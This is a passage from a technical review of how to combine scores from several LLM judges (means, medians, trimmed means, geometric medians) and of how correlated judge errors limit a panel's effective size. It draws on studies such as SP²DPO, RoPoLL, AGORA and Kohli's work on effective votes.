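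The rest of the difference comes from B, which reports a much larger gap than A and C. Averaging over annotators gives B's score a third of the weight. Under the median of medians, any score from B above 0.15 would give the same result. If B has detected a serious flaw that the others missed, the mean preserves that information. If B rates every gap highly, the developer should estimate its offset in the pilot and subtract it before combining the scores. He and colleagues propose an additive model for this purpose but do not test it.

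Offsets between wordings can also make the median less precise. If the cautious wording always gives the lowest of an annotator's three answers and another wording always gives the highest, the median is always the third wording's answer. The other two calls still protect against a misfire, but they add no precision. Subtracting each wording's offset before taking the median would let all three contribute.

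Reversing the order of the stages also changes the result. The medians over annotators are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.60 for the three wordings, and their mean gives a β of 0.111, compared with 0.098 for the SP²DPO order. The order still matters if both stages use a median, since combining annotators first gives a gap of 0.20 instead of 0.15. Only a mean at both stages gives the same answer in either order, and only if the grid is complete.

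### Where the median is needed

A median protects against a fault only if good answers outnumber bad ones among its inputs. A grid can have three kinds of fault: a single call may return a bad answer, an annotator may misread a pair in every wording, or a confusing wording may mislead every annotator. The table gives the share of pairs on which bad answers can determine the result after every median is taken in a three-by-three grid, if each kind of fault occurs independently with a probability of 10%.

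| Rule | Single calls fail | Annotators fail | Wordings fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all nine | 61.3% | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| Mean over wordings, then median over annotators | 18.1% | 2.8% | 27.1% |
| Median over wordings, then mean over annotators | 8.2% | 27.1% | 2.8% |
| Median over wordings, then median over annotators | 0.2% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Median of all nine | 0.1% | 2.8% | 2.8% |

The SP²DPO rule therefore protects well against a bad wording but gives no protection against a bad annotator. If C answered 1 in every wording, its median would be 1 and the pair's β would rise from 0.098 to 0.175. One annotator of three can move β by at most 0.27/3, or 0.09, but only because the scale is bounded, and a shift of 0.09 is not small when the correct β is about 0.1.

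A median over annotators would not have helped in this case. With C at 1, the other two annotators' medians are 0.06 and 0.55, so the median of the three rises from 0.15 to 0.55 and β rises from 0.071 to 0.179. The median guarantees only that the result stays between the two good annotators' values, which helps little when they disagree. If A and B had answered 0.10 and 0.15, the median would have given a β of about 0.07 and the mean about 0.14.

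The table also makes the pooled median look better than it is, because it shows only whether bad answers can take over and ignores smaller shifts. Suppose the third wording leads all three annotators to answer 0.90. Three bad answers in nine can't take over the pooled median, but they raise it to 0.50 and β to 0.165. The SP²DPO rule outvotes the bad wording within each annotator and gives a β of 0.103, close to the 0.098 it gave before. Combining each annotator's wordings first is therefore safer than pooling when faults come from wordings.

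Each median loses some precision on clean data, and the loss depends on the stage. The illustrative variance components from the pilot are 0.06 for annotators, 0.01 for wordings and 0.05 for the rest. If each annotator has its own three wordings and errors are normal, the mean of all nine answers has a variance of 0.027. A median over wordings followed by a mean over annotators raises it by 9%, to 0.029. A median at both stages raises it by nearly half, to about 0.039. The first median adds little variance because it doesn't affect the disagreement between annotators, which is the largest component. This is a good argument for the SP²DPO order, provided that wordings misfire more often than annotators do. If the pilot shows an annotator failing on whole pairs, the second median may be worth the lost precision.

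He and colleagues also list a trimmed mean and a Huber estimate over annotators as options, again without testing them. With three annotators, only the Huber estimate would add a new option, and only if the spread is estimated from the pilot.

### Votes and averages over wordings or models

Rahmani, Yilmaz and colleagues compared the two dimensions of the grid directly in *JudgeBlender* (2024). The task was to rate from 0 to 3 how relevant a passage is to a search query, using 4,423 query-passage pairs with human ratings. One panel ran three prompts on Llama 3 8B. The other ran one of those prompts on each of three models, Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, so both panels made three calls per item.

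| Panel | Rule | Cohen's kappa | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, three prompts | Majority vote | 0.240 | 0.477 |
| One model, three prompts | Mean | 0.238 | 0.489 |
| Three models, one prompt each | Majority vote | 0.255 | 0.478 |
| Three models, one prompt each | Mean | 0.250 | 0.483 |

Here a tied vote takes the average of the tied scores. Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, measures agreement corrected for chance. The vote scored higher on kappa and the mean scored higher on alpha, but the differences were too small to matter. Both panels include Llama with the same prompt as an individual annotator, and its kappa was 0.237 in one and 0.245 in the other. That difference of 0.008 is larger than the difference between the vote and the mean in either panel.

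The panels were more useful for protecting against a poor choice of prompt. Llama's three prompts had kappas of 0.047, 0.174 and 0.237 on their own, and combining them did about as well as the best prompt.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares rules for combining scores from paraphrased prompts by how well the results correlate with human scores. One rule keeps an item only if more than half the prompts give it the same score. Another uses the majority score when there is one and the average otherwise, so it covers every item.

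| Dataset | Most common score | Average | Over half agree, other items dropped | Over half agree, otherwise average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Dropping items gives the highest correlation on every dataset, but it is evaluated on a different and probably easier set of items. Among the rules that keep every item, the plain average gives the highest correlation on two of the three datasets. Taking the mode is worst on all three, which fits the earlier finding that it discards useful information.

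One drawback of averaging yes-or-no judgements is that the result can be a score no annotator gave. *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultations, therefore uses the median of three annotators. If two annotators find that a memo meets a requirement and one does not, the median is 1, while the mean is 0.67. In the two parts of the benchmark that call for the most professional judgement, switching to the mean would change more than half of the 3-annotator scores by over 0.05. When one annotator is excluded because it comes from the same company as the model under test, the benchmark averages the remaining two. For a soft label, however, a mean of 0.67 is reasonable because it records the disagreement, which the median would hide.

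### Combine linked numbers within each call

SP²DPO multiplies gap size by confidence before taking any median. Taking separate medians would be a mistake, because the two numbers describe one judgement. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) encountered this problem in an AI-refereed wargame, where a player proposes an action and a referee sets a difficulty and a modifier. The action succeeds if the roll of a 20-sided die plus the modifier reaches the difficulty. Four annotators from different companies formed the panel of referees: Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.6.

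At first, the panel used the median difficulty and the median modifier. Here are the four judgements of one action:

| Annotator | Difficulty | Modifier | Roll needed | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14 | +3 | 11 | 50% |
| Second | 11 | +3 | 8 | 65% |
| Third | 17 | +9 | 8 | 65% |
| Fourth | 12 | +6 | 6 | 75% |
| Separate medians | 13 | +4.5 | 8.5 | 60% |

Taking the medians separately gives a difficulty of 13 and a modifier of 4.5, a pair that no annotator gave. The second and third annotators gave very different difficulties, but their pairs imply exactly the same chance of success. Epstein's corrected rule converts each pair into a chance of success, takes the median of the four chances (65%), and works back to a difficulty. Across the experiment, the two rules set different difficulties on 307 of 378 rulings, with an average difference of 1.98 points and a maximum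 of 7. These differences show how much the choice of rule matters, but they don't measure accuracy, because the game has no correct rulings to compare with. Epstein also does not report how many successes would have become failures.

The same thing can happen in SP²DPO's data. In one published case, a user asks for a picture of a dog and both responses explain that they can't show one. GPT-5-mini's three calls gave gap sizes of 0.12, 0.05 and 0.12, with confidences of 0.60, 0.90 and 0.72. The products are 0.072, 0.045 and 0.086, with a median of 0.072. Multiplying the separate medians gives $0.12 \times 0.72 = 0.086$, which is 20% higher. The effect on β is tiny here, but it would be larger for a pair with a wide gap and uncertain annotators.

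The later step that maps gaps to β can come before or after averaging with the same result, because the mapping is a straight line. The order would matter with a curved mapping. For example, if β were $0.03 \times 10^{g}$, which also runs from 0.03 to 0.3, then for the annotator medians of 0.06, 0.55 and 0.15, mapping first and then averaging would give 0.061, while averaging first would give 0.054. When taking the median of an odd number of values instead, the order doesn't matter for any increasing mapping, because the same value stays in the middle.

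Reducing a judgement to a winner is the most extreme curved mapping, since it turns 0.51 and 0.99 into the same answer. That is why Wang and colleagues got better results by averaging the probabilities from the two response orders before picking a winner. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to whole panels. It merges the annotators' full probability distributions over scores, with weights that vary by item, before computing a single score. Its rank correlation with the reference scores was on average 0.079 higher than that of uniform log pooling, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities with equal weights. Log pooling is a risky default for a panel that may contain gross errors, because an annotator that gives the right score almost no probability can nearly rule it out. Liu, James and colleagues also found that the best method depended on the task and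 the annotators in the pool.

### Disagreement as a warning sign

A grid also shows how much the answers vary, and He and colleagues suggest using this variation to reduce β on doubtful pairs. Their untested proposal multiplies annotator $j$'s effective gap by $\exp(-\lambda\Delta_{ij})$, where $\Delta_{ij}$ is the MAD of the annotator's answers and the constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the reduction.

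In the example grid, this would penalise the wrong annotators. A's $\Delta$ is only 0.01, despite its outlying answer of 0.90, while B and C each have a $\Delta$ of 0.05. Because $\Delta$ resists outliers, it can't be used to detect them. The range would work better for that, since it is 0.85 for A and 0.10 for each of the others.

Even a sensible measure of spread may carry little information. Epstein expected the panel's rulings to be less stable when its members disagreed more about the chance of success. Compared with a fixed rulebook, the panel changed the outcome on 9.1% of rulings with a narrow spread and 10.5% of those with a wide one, and the correlation was 0.02. The rulebook isn't a standard of correctness, so spread might still predict errors in other settings. A developer should check this against human labels before relying on it.

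Averages can also hide the effect of a change in method. The panel reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, yet the number of successes rose by only 8, because most of the changes cancelled out. A developer who switches aggregation rules should therefore count how many individual labels change.

### What happened when He and colleagues trained on the results

He and colleagues trained several small models with SP²DPO and tested them on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's responses with a baseline's on 805 requests. Their main measure is the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the model would win if both responses were equally long. For comparison, they trained with ordinary DPO at β values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and with a random β for each pair.

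The table below gives length-controlled win rates in percent for the three models trained with the full grid. The single-call column covers nine training runs per model, each using one annotator and one wording.

| Model | Full grid | Single call: average (range) | Random β | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 6.82 | 6.52 (5.25–7.55) | 6.02 | 7.45 | 7.45 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 41.02 | 41.02 (39.20–42.15) | 39.35 | 40.59 | 41.08 |
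| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.19 | 32.60 (31.75–33.13) | 32.02 | 34.80 | 34.80 |

The full grid came close to tuned DPO but did not beat it on any of the three models, though it was slightly ahead on raw win rates, by 0.07 to 0.75 points. He and colleagues present the method mainly as a way to avoid tuning β for each model. But a fixed β of 0.1, a common default that needs no tuning or annotation calls, beat the full grid on two of the three models.

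The full grid beat random β every time, by 0.8 to 2.2 points, which suggests that the annotators' judgements carry some useful information. The comparison isn't quite fair, because random values between 0.03 and 0.3 average 0.165 and the annotators' values may have a different average. Shuffling the panel's own β values among the pairs would be a better control.

The best single-call runs beat tuned DPO on Qwen3 (7.55) and Gemma (42.15), but not on Llama (33.13) or Mistral 7B, where the best run scored 31.23 against tuned DPO's 32.57. He et al. picked these runs by their scores on the test itself. The best combination of annotator and wording differed from model to model, so a developer would have to train nine models to find it. Compared with the average single call, which represents an arbitrary choice, the full grid gained 0.3 points on Qwen3, nothing on Gemma and 1.6 points on Llama.

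These results don't isolate the effect of the aggregation rule. An appendix also includes runs that take the median over all three wordings for one annotator, and runs that take the mean over all three annotators for one wording. The median scored higher than the average of its component runs in four of seven cases, with an average gain of 0.4 points. The mean scored higher in five of eight cases, but with an average loss of 0.1 points. These comparisons change the number of calls as well as the rule. No run keeps the same nine calls while replacing the median over wordings with a mean, or the mean over annotators with a median.

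The differences are also small compared with the likely noise. For a win rate of about 40% on 805 requests, the standard error is about 1.7 points if every comparison is a plain win or loss. The difference between two models tested on the same requests may be less noisy, but training adds randomness too, and He and colleagues report one run per setting. With the comparison wording, Llama scored 33.13, 32.22 and 33.03 using the three annotators separately, but 30.82 using the average of their β values, barely above the 30.65 of the untrained starting point. Averaging three workable sets of β values is unlikely to do that much harm by itself, so part of the drop may be noise.

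Testing the rules properly would need no new annotation. The data file that He and colleagues describe contains all nine judgements of every pair, so anyone with the file could recompute β under each rule and train several models on each version.

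## What tests of the aggregation rules have found

Some tests of aggregation rules replace a share of the judgements with deliberately bad ones, so the failure rate is known but the failures are artificial. Others keep the annotators' real errors and compare each rule's results with human ratings. Robust rules do better with injected errors, sometimes by a wide margin. With real errors, the differences between rules are small, and the mean often matches or beats the median.

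### How Acharya and colleagues injected errors

In the RoPoLL experiments, Acharya and colleagues had 13 open-weight models score responses from three datasets:

- HelpSteer 2: 1,000 responses that trained people had rated from 0 to 4 on five attributes.
- UltraFeedback: 1,000 responses with GPT-4's ratings as the reference, so accuracy here means agreement with GPT-4.
- HelpSteer 3: human preferences between two responses, each expressed as one number from −4 to 4. The paper's description of the set-up gives 2,017 comparisons, but its table of released data lists 100 and describes them as the ones used in the experiments.

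They formed four panels of three annotators and corrupted each judgement independently, at rates from 10% to 50%. There were four types of corruption:

- Zeros: every attribute gets 0, as when a parser fails.
- Inverted scores: on a scale from 0 to 4, a response that deserves 3 gets 1.
- Random extremes: each attribute gets the lowest or highest score at random.
- Far outliers: each attribute gets the right score plus 10, plus a random amount that is occasionally enormous.

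Acharya and colleagues then combined the same three judgements using the mean, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median. They compared the results with the reference scores using root mean squared error (RMSE), which gives large errors extra weight.

### Failures that agree and failures that don't

Among the types of corruption that used only possible scores, the geometric median had its clearest advantage when the corrupted scores were random extremes. At a 30% corruption rate on HelpSteer 2, one panel of small models had an RMSE of 1.18 with the geometric median, 19% lower than the RMSE of about 1.45 with the mean. The coordinate-wise median did worse than the geometric median on this type of corruption.

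With zeros and inverted scores, the mean and the geometric median differed by at most 0.3 for the panel of larger models. Acharya and colleagues call this difference small, although 0.3 is slightly more than the 0.27 gap in the test with random extremes.

They explain the similar results by saying that zeros and inverted scores preserve the mean, but this can't be right for zeros. If a response deserves 3 and 30% of its judgements are 0, the average falls to 2.1. If those judgements are instead randomly 0 or 4, they average 2, and the overall average falls only to 2.7.

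A better explanation is that failed annotators agree with one another in the first case but not in the second. Suppose a response deserves 3 on all five attributes, one annotator is exactly right and the other two fail:

| The two bad judgements | Mean | Coordinate-wise median | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) twice | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| (0, 0, 4, 4, 4) and (4, 4, 0, 0, 4) | (2.3, 2.3, 2.3, 2.3, 3.7) | (3, 3, 3, 3, 4) | (3, 3, 3, 3, 3) |

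When two of the three judgements are zeros, they form a majority, so both medians move to 0, while the mean keeps a third of the good judgement. When two are random extremes, they usually point in different directions. In this example they nearly cancel, and the geometric median still returns the right answer. Other combinations of extremes pull it part of the way from that answer.

A median can have a larger RMSE than the mean if failures return the same score. The next table assumes that the response's correct score is 3, good annotators give exactly that score, and every failure returns 0. Under these assumptions, the coordinate-wise and geometric medians are identical.

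| Share of judgements that fail | RMSE of the mean | RMSE of the median |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 1.20 | 1.39 |
| 50% | 1.73 | 2.12 |

The median and the mean perform equally well when one judgement in six fails. The median does better below that rate because it corrects most failures. At higher rates, two of the three annotators fail together often enough that the median's rare but complete errors outweigh the mean's frequent partial ones.

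The advantage under random extremes is therefore weak evidence that the rule would help with real panels. Acharya and colleagues use this corruption to represent annotators that confuse attributes, but the only natural failure rate they measured was for unreadable outputs. Those outputs are all scored as zero, and a better parser can mark them as missing. Annotators that give every response full marks would also produce matching scores rather than random ones.

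### An RMSE of 4,951 on a scale from 0 to 4

The aggregation rules differed most with far outliers. At a 40% corruption rate on HelpSteer 2, the mean had an RMSE of about 4,951, roughly 540 times the geometric median's RMSE of about 9.2.

Both numbers are too high for a usable panel. On the 0-to-4 scale, a valid score can be wrong by at most 4, and giving every response a 2 would limit the error to 2. The geometric median does badly because at least two of the three judgements are corrupt on 35% of items.

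The ratio is also not very meaningful, because a different set of random draws could give a very different one. The random part of each outlier follows a Cauchy distribution, which has no finite variance, so the mean's RMSE depends heavily on the few largest draws and wouldn't converge with more items.

A range check would prevent almost all of this damage. For a response that deserves 3, only about 6% of the corrupted scores would fall between 0 and 4, and the chance that all five attribute scores do is below one in a million. After the check, at least one good judgement would remain on 94% of items, and the ordinary mean of the remaining judgements would work well.

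The conference abstract by Acharya and colleagues reports that their method reduces RMSE by one to three orders of magnitude on far outliers and random extremes. The full results support this only for far outliers. For random extremes, RMSE fell by 19% in the main comparison.

### Without injected errors, the mean did slightly better

At a corruption rate of zero, Acharya and colleagues discarded unreadable outputs and combined the other judgements unchanged. The geometric median had a higher RMSE than the mean in every comparison, by 0.01% to 6.4%, with a median increase of 0.9%. They describe this as a small insurance premium. But the judgements they combined still contained the annotators' other real mistakes, so this was also a test on natural errors, and the mean was slightly more accurate.

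The value of the geometric median's protection depends on how often annotators fail. On HelpSteer 2, 0.6% of outputs were unreadable on average. If a panel's ordinary RMSE is 1 and each unreadable output turns a score of 3 into 0, these failures would raise the mean's RMSE by about 0.9%, the same as the typical increase from switching to the geometric median. At the 3.4% failure rate on HelpSteer 3, the same assumptions give an increase of about 5% for the mean, compared with 1.5% for the median. Recording the failures as missing would avoid both increases without changing the rule.

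Acharya and colleagues also ran a control with noisy but unbiased judgements. They replaced some of the real judgements with the right score plus normal noise (standard deviation 0.8), limited to the valid range. All three rules became more accurate as the share of replacements grew, and the mean was slightly more accurate than the other two. This suggests that the replacements were better than the real judgements.

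They conclude that the geometric median's advantage comes from resisting biased failures, not from resisting imprecise judgements. The control supports this but doesn't show how often real annotators fail in a biased way.

### The trimmed mean was barely tested

Acharya and colleagues write that their experiments compare the geometric median with the trimmed mean, and they cite a graph of the results for far outliers. That graph shows the mean, the geometric median and the best single annotator, but not the trimmed mean. Their main experiments with real annotators also leave out the trimmed mean.

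The trimmed mean appears only in a simulation with artificial scores, where 30% of the judgements are too high by 10 on every attribute. It drops the 15% of judgements farthest from the average, which removes only half the bad ones. The other half make up about 18% of what remains, so the result is still too high by about 1.8 per attribute, compared with 3 for the ordinary mean. Dropping 30% would have removed all the bad judgements.

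The simulation shows that trimming fails when it removes too few scores, which follows from its breakdown point. It doesn't test dropping the highest and lowest scores, which is the rule a developer would probably use on a panel of five.

### Mean, median and trimmed mean on real judgements

Ahn (2026) did test that rule in *AGORA*. The paper mainly introduces a method that weights annotators by their estimated reliability, but it includes the three simple rules as baselines. The panel consisted of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7-Flash and Nemotron-120B. Ahn chose these models before fitting any method and without looking at the human ratings.

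The annotator models scored 1,600 news summaries (SummEval), 360 dialogue responses (Topical-Chat) and 19,725 English–German translations (WMT22). The table shows the rank correlation between the combined scores and the human ratings, averaged over the qualities that people rated. The rows for 50 items are averages over 50 random subsets.

| Items scored | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
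| SummEval, all | 0.521 | 0.523 | 0.538 |
| Topical-Chat, all | 0.672 | 0.643 | 0.674 |
| WMT22, all | 0.416 | 0.406 | 0.418 |
| SummEval, 50 items | 0.526 | 0.529 | 0.545 |
| Topical-Chat, 50 items | 0.668 | 0.643 | 0.672 |
| WMT22, 50 items | 0.402 | 0.402 | 0.400 |

The trimmed mean has the highest correlation on all three full datasets. It beats the mean by 0.017 on SummEval but by only 0.002 on the other two, and on small samples from WMT22 it comes last by 0.002. Ahn reports no significance test comparing the three rules. Trimming seems to have helped on SummEval and made little difference elsewhere.

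The median was 0.029 below the mean on Topical-Chat and 0.010 below it on WMT22, and only 0.002 above it on SummEval. Across these panels, the median lost more by discarding information than it gained by resisting two bad scores out of five.

### Why dropping one score at each end can help

Ahn doesn't explain the trimmed mean's lead, but a small example shows how it can beat both alternatives. Five annotators score two responses from 1 to 5:

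| | Scores | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 5, 5, 4, 4, 1 | 3.8 | 4 | 4.33 |
| Response 2 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 3 | 3.8 | 4 | 4.00 |

If the score of 1 is a mistake, Response 1 is better. The mean doesn't show this because the 1 offsets the two scores of 5. The median is unaffected by the 1, but also by the 5s. The trimmed mean drops the 1 and keeps one 5, which is enough to separate the responses. But if the fifth annotator had given the 1 because of a real flaw, trimming would have hidden that flaw.

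Coarse scales make the median's ties more common. With five annotators, the number of different values that each rule can return is:

| Scale | Median | Trimmed mean | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 points | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| 5 points | 5 | 13 | 21 |

Five of the six qualities in Topical-Chat are rated on scales of only two or three points, which may be why the median did worst there. Medians can tie on such short scales, and a tie between two responses leaves a developer without a preference label for training.

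The median may also have done worse because the annotators varied in quality. On Topical-Chat, Claude's scores correlated at 0.70 with the human ratings, while the other four annotators' scores correlated at between 0.44 and 0.50. When Claude correctly gives a higher score than the others, the mean rises but the median may not move. If the annotators were equally good, the median might trail the mean by less.

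Ahn's comparison also put the median and trimmed mean at a disadvantage because it used raw scores. Annotators' offsets can change the ranking by median or trimmed mean but not the ranking by mean. If one annotator is always the strictest and another always the most generous, a trimmed mean of five drops the same two annotators every time, whether or not they made a mistake. Correcting offsets first would let these rules drop scores that are unusual for the annotator who gave them, and would also break many ties. Ahn did not test this correction, which could change which rule performs best.

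### How often the median and mean differ

*DLawBench*, the benchmark of legal consultations, offers a much larger comparison of the mean and median, but without human scores to judge them against. The comparison covers 168,383 cases in which all three annotators (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) gave a score from 0 to 1. The table shows how far the mean was from the median for the five basic measures.

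| What the annotators scored | Average difference | Share of differences above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal issues the memo resolved | 0.066 | 51.3% |
| Necessary questions the model asked | 0.061 | 50.3% |
| Facts the memo covered | 0.037 | 27.3% |
| Claims with support | 0.037 | 28.7% |
| Facts the memo treated correctly | 0.035 | 25.9% |

With three scores, the mean and median differ by a third of how much farther one outer score is from the median than the other. An average difference of 0.066 therefore means that one outer score was typically about 0.2 farther from the median than the other. The largest possible difference is 0.333, when two annotators give 1 and the third gives 0, or the reverse. Four of the five measures had a difference this large at least once.

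These figures show how often the choice of rule matters, but not which rule is right. The benchmark paper favors the median because it follows the two annotators who agree. This is sensible if the third annotator is careless, but harmful if only the third noticed an error.

The choice of rule could also affect the ranking of models. Kimi-K2.6, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro score 0.424, 0.418 and 0.415 for legal reasoning, while switching rules changes an individual legal-reasoning score by 0.038 on average. These changes may cancel out over many consultations, but the benchmark includes no ranking based on the mean. Its published ranking already mixes the two rules, because models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not scored by their own company's annotator and get the mean of the other two scores.

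When annotators vote on a score, the treatment of ties can matter more than the choice between a vote and a mean. In the study of search relevance by Rahmani and colleagues, a majority vote that averaged tied scores did about as well as the mean. For the panel of three prompts, other ways to settle ties changed the result much more:

| Score used for a tie | Kappa, three prompts | Kappa, three models |
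|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.244 | 0.262 |
| Average | 0.240 | 0.255 |
| Highest | 0.222 | 0.254 |
| Lowest | 0.202 | 0.260 |

Rahmani and colleagues did not test the median, but for three scores it equals a majority vote that breaks ties by taking the middle score. The median would probably give results close to those of the average.

### M-estimators and preference accuracy

None of these experiments used an M-estimator to combine annotators' judgements. *Evidence-grounded large language models guide perovskite solar cell design and optimization* (Chen, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses one, Huber's rule, to combine a model's scores on 800 questions about perovskite solar cells into one overall result. This limits the effect of a few unusually good or bad answers. The benchmark doesn't show how well the rule works when three or five annotators disagree about the same answer.

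The case for using a Huber estimate on a panel is therefore theoretical. Ahn's results for light trimming lend some support to a compromise between the mean and the median, but unlike Huber's rule, the trimmed mean drops the outer scores even when they are reasonable.

A first test could compare the mean, median, trimmed mean and Huber estimate on the same natural errors without new calls to annotators, using the about 28,000 sets of scores that Acharya and colleagues have released with the reference ratings. The file records unreadable outputs as zeros, which the tester should first change to missing values.

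Such a test should also count how often each rule picks the better response. Acharya and colleagues don't report this, and Ahn reports it for the mean (61.9% on WMT22) but not for the median or trimmed mean. RMSE penalises a constant offset, even though the offset cancels when the same annotators score both responses. Ahn's rank correlations compare items across different source texts, whereas a preference label compares two responses to the same request. The released data include only 100 direct comparisons from HelpSteer 3. If a rule is right about 70% of the time, the standard error on 100 pairs is 4.6 percentage points, too large to detect the small differences seen so far. On the full set of 2,017 pairs, which Acharya and colleagues offer on request, it would be about 1 point.

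## Shared errors and the number of annotators worth paying for

Robust rules protect against a few annotators that differ from the rest, but not against a mistake that most of the panel makes. Suppose a padded response deserves a 3, but three of five annotators add a point for length. The scores are 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3. The median is 4 and the mean is 3.6, so the median is further from the correct score. If a concise rival deserves a 4 and gets 4, 4, 4, 4 and 3, its mean is still higher, at 3.8 to 3.6, but the medians tie.

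The median would have been correct if only two annotators had added the point. A panel's value therefore depends on how often its members make the same error.

### The effective number of annotators

Suppose that each of $N$ annotators makes errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and that the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average error combines $N$ variances with $N(N-1)$ covariances, each equal to $\rho\sigma^2$:

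$$\frac{N\sigma^2 + N(N-1)\rho\sigma^2}{N^2} = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+(N-1)\rho}{N}$$

With independent errors, $n$ annotators would have a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives the effective number of annotators, a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

$N$ annotators with a correlation of $\rho$ are equivalent to $N/(1 + (N-1)\rho)$ independent ones, which approaches $1/\rho$ as $N$ grows. Nine annotators with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391) = 2.18$ independent ones, and adding more with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.56.

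| Error correlation | 3 annotators | 5 annotators | 9 annotators | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.50 | 3.57 | 5.00 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 2.78 | 3.46 | 5 |
| 0.391 | 1.68 | 1.95 | 2.18 | 2.56 |
| 0.56 | 1.42 | 1.54 | 1.64 | 1.79 |

The shared error $s_i$ limits how much adding annotators can help. If $s_i$ has variance $S$ and each annotator's own error has variance $V$, then the correlation between two annotators' errors is $\rho = S/(S+V)$. Averaging reduces the contribution of $V$ but not of $S$. Measuring $S$ requires trusted labels.

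Shared error also changes how to divide a budget between annotators and wordings. With the pilot's illustrative variances, nine annotators with one wording each would pick the wrong winner on 4% of close pairs, and three annotators with three wordings each would do so on 11%. Adding a shared variance of 0.05, which makes $\rho$ about 0.29, raises these rates to 21% and 24%. The six extra annotators then prevent only 3 errors per hundred close pairs, compared with 7 without the shared variance.

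### Nine models, about two independent votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. In two of the three main datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, the task is to choose which of two hypotheses better explains some observations. Kohli drew 1,000 items from each dataset, each with 100 human labels, and treated the most common label as correct.

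| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Effective number of annotators | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy of the panel's vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Predicted accuracy with independent votes | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |

The panel barely beat its best member on MNLI and did worse than it on the other two datasets. Even unanimous agreement was weak evidence that a label was correct. All nine models agreed on 319 MNLI items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their votes had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

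Most of the benefit came from the first few models. Panels of five had an average effective number of 1.96, so the last four models together added 0.22. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used 32 models on the same three tasks and found an effective number of only 1.97 to 2.23.

Changing the prompt didn't help Kohli's panel much either. On MNLI, the effective number stayed between 2.15 and 2.18 with a reworded prompt, a different label order or a higher temperature. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94 and cut the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

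Kohli also tried weighting votes by each model's accuracy and using the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates error rates from the votes alone. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent votes. A third method, which based weights on the error correlations, closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but made the panel less accurate on AlphaNLI. Kohli expects CARE, which models shared causes of error, to be limited in the same way, but did not test it.

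### What the independent panel assumes

The prediction for independent votes comes from a simulation. Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much people disagreed about them. For each right answer within each group, Kohli then measured how often each model gave each possible answer. The simulation draws every vote independently at those rates, so it treats items in the same group with the same right answer as equally hard.

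That assumption matters because the majority's accuracy depends on whether annotators fail on the same items. Suppose nine annotators are each right 70% of the time. If each has an independent 70% chance on every item, the majority is right 90% of the time. If they all succeed on the same 70% of items and all fail on the rest, the majority is right only 70% of the time. A simulation that treats all items as one group would predict 90% in both cases. Using ten groups instead of three raised the share of the MNLI gap that difficulty explains from 6.8% to 13.5%, but human disagreement is an imperfect measure of how hard items are for models.

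The gap therefore measures the accuracy lost to shared errors, whatever causes them. A better rule might not be able to recover all of that accuracy, so "at most 11%" is a share of a total that may not be fully recoverable.

Some of the shared errors may also be reasonable answers. On the 51 MNLI items that all nine models got wrong, an average of 35% of the human labels matched the panel's answer. But ambiguity can't explain all of the shared errors, because the effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

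Pairs of these models had an average effective number of 1.45, so an effective number of two for all nine does not mean that two of them could replace the full set. The formula also describes the variance of an average error and does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

### Does this hold for preference labels?

Kohli repeated the test on 1,000 RewardBench pairs. The error correlation was 0.440 and the effective number 1.99. The panel chose the better response in 92.7% of pairs, compared with 95.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone. This is good evidence that the problem extends to preferences, although the exact figure may not carry over. Kohli randomised the order of the responses but did not average over both orders, and all nine models leaned towards the response labelled A. This shared bias would have made their errors more alike where they saw the same order, and the two-order check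 would cancel much of it. RewardBench also has clear right answers, which many preference pairs lack.

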